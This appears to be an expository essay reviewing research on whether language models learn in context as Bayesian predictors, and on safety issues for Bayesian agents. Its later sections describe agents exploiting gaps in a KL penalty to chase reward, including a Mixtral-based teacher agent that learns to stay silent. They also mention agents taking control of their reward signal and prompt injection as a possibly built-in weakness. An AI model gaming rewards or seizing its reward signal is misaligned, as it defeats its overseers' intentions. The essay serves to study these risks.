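In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the martingale property, which every Bayesian predictor has if it treats the order of its data as irrelevant. Adding data sampled from the predictor's own forecasts must not change its forecast on average. For example, after two heads and one tail, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 3/5. After one more sampled flip, the forecast becomes 2/3 with probability 3/5 or 1/2 with probability 2/5, so the average is still 3/5.

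Falck and colleagues showed language models 50 coin flips, had them generate more, and checked whether their forecasts drifted. Most models passed over 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent over 100. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

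The tests rule out the simplest version of the claim, that a language model shown a string of flips predicts like a statistician who assumes one fixed coin, but they leave open a Bayesian mixture with other assumptions. Partition Tree Weighting, the exact Bayesian algorithm for coins that may change, would also fail these tests, because its forecast for a distant flip is closer to 1/2 than its forecast for the next one. A mixture over the sources of human text may well treat order as informative. But nobody knows what that mixture is, so this defence could be used to explain almost any result.

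Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the exact property fails and measure how much this increases log loss. After 256 flips, and with 1% uniform guessing blended in, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters lost only 0.020 and 0.011 bits more per prediction than a Bayesian predictor. These gaps are small, but by that point there is little left to learn. The Bayesian predictor itself loses only about 0.003 bits more per flip than someone who knows the coin's bias, so the models' extra loss is roughly four to seven times as large.

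In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) likewise found that language models broadly update as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of the error comes from poor priors. The flips in the prompt affected the models' predictions more than explicit instructions about the coin's bias did, so a plain-language description may not easily do what a sample of flips cannot.

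Results are less favorable when researchers ask the question in a conversation. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models 100 coin flips, one per turn, and asked them to predict the next one each time. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 1/2, while the larger models' often overshot towards 0 or 1. This goes against the expectation, stated in the 2025 paper, that models approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve. But these models were tuned to follow instructions, and a model that has learned to give the best answer may put most of its probability on the likelier side. Chlon and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, so the form of the question probably explains part of the difference in results.

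In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A true Bayesian predictor would need no settling-in period. Kim and colleagues also note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it.

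Newer models can do much better when they reason in writing before they answer. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and gave models the prior probabilities, the rules linking proteins to measurements, and some results. Without written reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct class was at least 30 percentage points below an ideal reasoner's, but Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal reasoner when it reasoned in writing. When the rules were too complex for an exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results, but got close to the right answer once it could run code.

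These successes do not show that the networks are amortised Bayesian predictors. A model that writes out Bayes' rule and applies it is doing an explicit calculation, whereas the argument from log loss is about the probabilities the model produces in a single pass. In Filbry's tests, the poor answers were those given without written reasoning. But the invented worlds were deliberately unlike anything in training, so the theory did not guarantee good answers there.

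### Limits that the 2025 paper concedes

Genewein and colleagues concede that large models may not meet the two conditions for matching the ideal predictor, realizability and convergence. They list finite training data and inputs unlike anything the model has seen as further limitations. They also say the Bayesian view cannot explain everything that happens in context in models of this size.

Unfamiliar inputs lead to larger errors even when the other conditions nearly hold. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained a Transformer with 2.7 million parameters to track a hidden Markov model over 20 steps. Within those 20 steps, its uncertainty differed from the exact Bayesian value by less than 0.0001 bits on average. Over 50 steps, the average error was about 0.03 bits, some 400 times as large, though it grew smoothly.

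The derivation covers a network trained only to predict, but most language models also go through post-training, which trains them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Falck and colleagues suggest this may be why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin tests than the largest version of GPT-3, which came before instruction tuning.

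## What does the Bayesian view imply for the safety of learned agents?

In 2021, Genewein worked in DeepMind's safety analysis team. The team's paper *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) argues that an agent trained across many tasks can develop its own algorithms for everything from perception to action. Its designers know the architecture, training method and data, but they generally can't predict its behaviour from these. The team believes that deploying such agents safely requires explanations that people can understand.

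The Bayesian view could supply part of an explanation, though this is an inference. If a network approximates a known ideal, an inspector can calculate what the ideal would do in a new situation and check whether the network departs from it. This works only where the network stays close to the ideal, and Li and Teng's result on rare tasks means that good average performance does not guarantee this. The inspector must also be able to compute the ideal, which nobody can do for large language models.

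Even an ideal predictor can be unsafe. It can predict an expert's behaviour perfectly and still fail badly when it has to act in the expert's place.

### When a model treats its own action as evidence

In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, including Genewein, explain how this failure happens. They start with a sequence model trained on recordings of an expert's actions and the observations that followed. A developer turns the model into an agent by having it repeatedly sample an action from its prediction of what the expert would do next and add that action to the history.

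A model that imitates an expert can go wrong when the expert knew something the model does not. During training, the model learned to treat the expert's actions as clues to that hidden knowledge. It then treats its own actions as clues too, although it chose them without the knowledge. The paper calls the resulting false belief a delusion. In its smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the expert always knows which is which. A model imitating this expert picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize.

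With less extreme numbers, suppose that one of two boxes is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The expert picks the good box 90% of the time. The good box pays out 80% of the time, and the other box pays out 20% of the time. The model picks box A and gets nothing.

If the model treats its own pick as evidence, it compares 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 for "A is good" with 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 for "B is good", which gives A a probability of 0.09/0.13, or 69%. If it leaves out the pick, it compares 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 with 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, which gives A only 20%. The correct answer is 20%, but 69% would have been correct if the expert had made the pick.

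The error gets worse with repetition. Suppose that the same box stays good and the model keeps picking A and getting nothing:

| Failed picks of A | Probability that A is good, with picks as evidence | Probability that A is good, with picks as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 20% |
| 2 | 84% | 6% |
| 3 | 92% | 2% |

Each pick of A counts 9 to 1 in favour of A, while each failure counts only 4 to 1 against it. The model therefore becomes more confident in whichever box it picks, even when the pick fails.

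In general, write θ for what the expert knew, a for the action and o for the observation. The two ways of updating are:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and do(a) marks the action as an intervention, meaning that the agent chose it. The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken that action. An intervention removes this factor, so the agent learns from the effects of its action but not from having chosen it.

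Using the second formula requires knowing what causes what. If the pick determined which box was good, it would be informative. The two formulas agree when the agent can see θ, so delusions matter less when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. If the model treats its own pull as evidence of which arm is best, a pull that pays nothing still doubles that arm's odds against any other. They ran each method three times for 20 rounds. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it got stuck on a wrong arm in two runs, and in one of these it pulled the same arm 19 times for five payouts. When it treated them as interventions, it explored more, and over the last five rounds of each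 run it pulled the best arm 14 times out of 15 in total. Three runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the results match the formulas' predictions.

Better training on the same recordings would not help. A network that perfectly matched the Bayesian mixture predictor would give box A a probability of 69%, because that is the right prediction for someone watching the expert.

### Teaching the difference

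Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure that uses two kinds of signal:

1. Draw a task and show it to the expert but not to the agent.
2. Have the agent predict the expert's action, then sample its own action from that prediction.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done at this point, and lower the agent's log loss on the answer. This is the counterfactual signal, since the expert's action never takes place.
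4. Discard the expert's answer, carry out the agent's action, and train the agent to predict the observation that follows. This is the factual signal.

This works for the same reason that ordinary training produces a Bayesian predictor. The agent picks without knowing the task, so its picks are unrelated to which box is good. A is the good box in 20% of the training sequences where the agent picked A and got nothing. If the expert picks next, it chooses A in 26% of these sequences, and the network learns that frequency. In recordings of the expert alone, the expert chooses A again in 65% of the sequences where it first picked A and got nothing.

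The procedure resembles DAgger, an older method in which an expert labels the situations that a student reaches. DAgger addresses the errors a student makes in situations that the expert's recordings don't cover, but a delusion remains even if the recordings cover every possible sequence.

Training an agent from recordings without a live expert is a serious difficulty. If the agent's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. The developer cannot switch to another recording that begins with the agent's action, because the expert in that recording may have known something different. Ortega and colleagues left this problem open and concluded that any solution needs assumptions about the hidden factor.

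### Delusions in language models

For a language model in conversation, the user's words are observations and its own words are actions. Both appear as ordinary text in the same context, so the model can treat its own earlier guess as evidence that the guess was right. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that keeps offering cheeseburgers after a customer says the menu is tacos. They argue that to avoid this, a model would have to learn to process tokens differently depending on who produced them. They also warn that if generated text enters later training data, retraining will confirm the model's existing errors.

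It is unclear how often today's language-model agents make this mistake. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested a related failure by giving 14 models true but fragmentary evidence, arranged to suggest a rumour that no single fragment established. The attack succeeded more than 65% of the time against 12 of them. The agents treated their own interpretation as though the observations had established it. This resembles a delusion, in which an agent treats its own actions as clues to an expert's knowledge, but here the agents misread observations that an attacker had chosen.

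Training by interaction should reduce the problem in principle. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on the rewards its own actions bring. It normally treats those actions as inputs chosen from outside the model of the world, which leads to the correct update. But most language-model agents are first trained on text that other people wrote, and the theory does not establish how much later training corrects the habits learned from that text.

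### Finding out what an agent responds to

Someone inspecting an agent faces a problem similar to the agent's own, because they cannot tell what causes its behaviour just by watching it. Déletang and colleagues therefore intervene on the agent's surroundings. In one of their six small test cases, an agent walks down a corridor and turns left or right to reach a reward. One agent had trained only in mazes where sand on the floor meant the reward was on the left and grass meant it was on the right. Another had trained on all four combinations of floor and reward position.

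Both agents went left about 99.6% of the time when the reward was on the left. The researchers then moved the reward independently of the floor. The second agent still followed the reward 99.6% of the time, but the first went left only 53.6% of the time, because it was following the floor. This is unsurprising from a Bayesian point of view, because the floor and the reward carried the same information in the first agent's training tasks, so nothing favoured one cue over the other.

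In another test, agents had to remember a cue from the start of a corridor. An agent without internal memory succeeded at least 97% of the time by walking along one wall and using its position as a reminder. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, it succeeded at most 11% of the time, while an agent with internal memory was unaffected by the push.

These tests found faults that ordinary performance scores would have missed. However, the inspector must first guess which factor to change. This was easy in a maze with two kinds of floor. Déletang and colleagues admit that the work is laborious and that they don't know how to automate it. They think the method could also apply to language models, where finding the right hypotheses may be harder.

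### Risk and ambiguity

We can also use the Bayesian ideal to predict what a well-trained agent will ignore. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), including Genewein, point out that a Bayes-optimal agent considers only the expected reward. It is indifferent between a certain payoff of zero and an even chance of winning or losing one point. It also acts on a guessed probability as it would on a known one. Economists call uncertainty with known probabilities risk, and uncertainty with unknown probabilities ambiguity.

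The paper uses Daniel Ellsberg's classic experiments to answer a possible Bayesian objection, that a suitable prior over the unknown probabilities would make the agent cautious. If someone avoids an urn of unknown contents because they expect too many losing red marbles, the same prior should make them prefer that urn when red becomes the winning colour. People tend to avoid it in both cases, which no single prior explains.

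The researchers made agents sensitive to risk by having the training environment react to the agent's own value estimates. They multiplied the probability of each outcome by exp(β × its estimated value) and rescaled. A negative β lowers the probability of outcomes the agent values highly, so the agent learns to value an option at roughly its mean reward plus β times its variance. With β = −1, agents chose a certain payoff of zero over a mixed urn most of the time.

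To study ambiguity, they trained 20 agents on urns with familiar marbles. These agents tended to disagree about colours they had never seen. A second-level agent then trained with blue marbles, which were new to the first 20, and learned to act on the average and spread of their estimates. If blue marbles had lost points in training, the full system avoided urns with yellow marbles, which no part of it had seen before. If blue marbles had earned points, it preferred those urns.

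The system therefore learned how to respond to novelty in general, which would be useful for safety. But it learned this from the novel cases its trainers chose, and a bad choice could make it reckless. Caution also had a drawback in a grid world, where agents that avoided unfamiliar marbles picked up slightly fewer of the good ones.

### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

Developers commonly take a language model trained on human text and improve it with reinforcement learning. They penalise the new model for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original, a measure of how far it has moved. They hope that an agent close to a model of human behaviour will not do anything that people would never do.

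*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail when the original model is a Bayesian imitator. One reason is that the divergence depends on direction. Training keeps the imitator from ruling out what people do, but the imitator may still give some probability to things they never do. If people never take an action and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million, an agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

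Their main theorem concerns an imitator based on Solomonoff induction. For every program that predicts human behaviour, there is another, longer by a small number of bits Δ, that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs and then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The longer program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original, and keeps that relative weight until the event because the two programs' predictions match. An agent can therefore wait for the event and pursue reward from then on, for any length of time, while its total divergence from the imitator stays at or below about Δ bits.

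More human data helps very little. It increases the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, but that complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, for this purpose, "we should not strive to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation".

They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the model the agent had to stay close to. With a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits) for divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none of it.

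With a budget of 10 nats, which roughly allows behaviour that Mixtral would show once in 22,000 conversations, the agent moved partway towards the same behaviour. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's model of it. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's teaching above that of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons.

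The experiment supports part of the theory, because the agent found a simple behaviour that the imitator had not ruled out and continued it with little penalty. It doesn't show that reward-seeking strategies are generally simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues also accept that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and that the systems they tested were too weak to show the full failure.

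They propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible enough and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses, an agent that stays within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the person. Requests for help become rare over time.

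Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. A group of models, like the one Grau-Moya's team used to detect ambiguity, might approximate it. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this approximation where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out an important hypothesis.

### The upper limit of machine intelligence

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues ask how AI might develop beyond human level. They take the upper limit to be AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote both this work and the paper on imitators. AIXI uses Solomonoff induction to predict how its environment will respond to its actions, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward over a chosen time horizon. This makes it Bayes-optimal over all computable environments, though other agents can do better in particular ones.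 Like Solomonoff induction, it can only be approximated.

The report connects this ideal to present methods in two steps. First, training on log loss can in principle approach Solomonoff induction, as the work on random programs showed. Second, adding planning, through reinforcement learning or software that lets a model search among possible actions, would give something closer to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues infer that the present approach might reach superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers", but they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

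They give several reasons for caution. The argument assumes networks and training methods powerful enough to approach the ideal, and nobody knows how well present agents approximate the planning part. AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable hypotheses and is not itself computable. Recent work extends the theory to address this. Average performance over all computable worlds may be a poor measure of usefulness in ours. Most of the report surveys possible routes to superintelligence and obstacles along them.

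Some of the obstacles Genewein and colleagues list are safety problems, including delusions that come from learning to act from other people's data, and poor handling of risk and ambiguity. They write that such problems have lessened in newer models but might still require major changes, though they cite no test showing that delusions have become rarer.

They also suggest that vulnerability to prompt injection, in which inserted text overrides a developer's instructions, may be a necessary property of optimal predictors trained on changing sources. This may be because, as the 2023 study of such sources suggests, a good predictor has to be ready to discard what it inferred from earlier text when later text signals a change. If this is right, better prediction alone will not remove the vulnerability.

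AIXI's optimality does not make it safe, because AIXI maximises whatever reward it receives, even one that its designers specified badly. Cohen and colleagues consider such agents, which might earn the most reward by taking control of the reward signal. Genewein and colleagues regard evaluation as another unsolved problem. AI could help people produce more tests, but nobody yet has a general way to measure systems above human level and ensure that they are safe.
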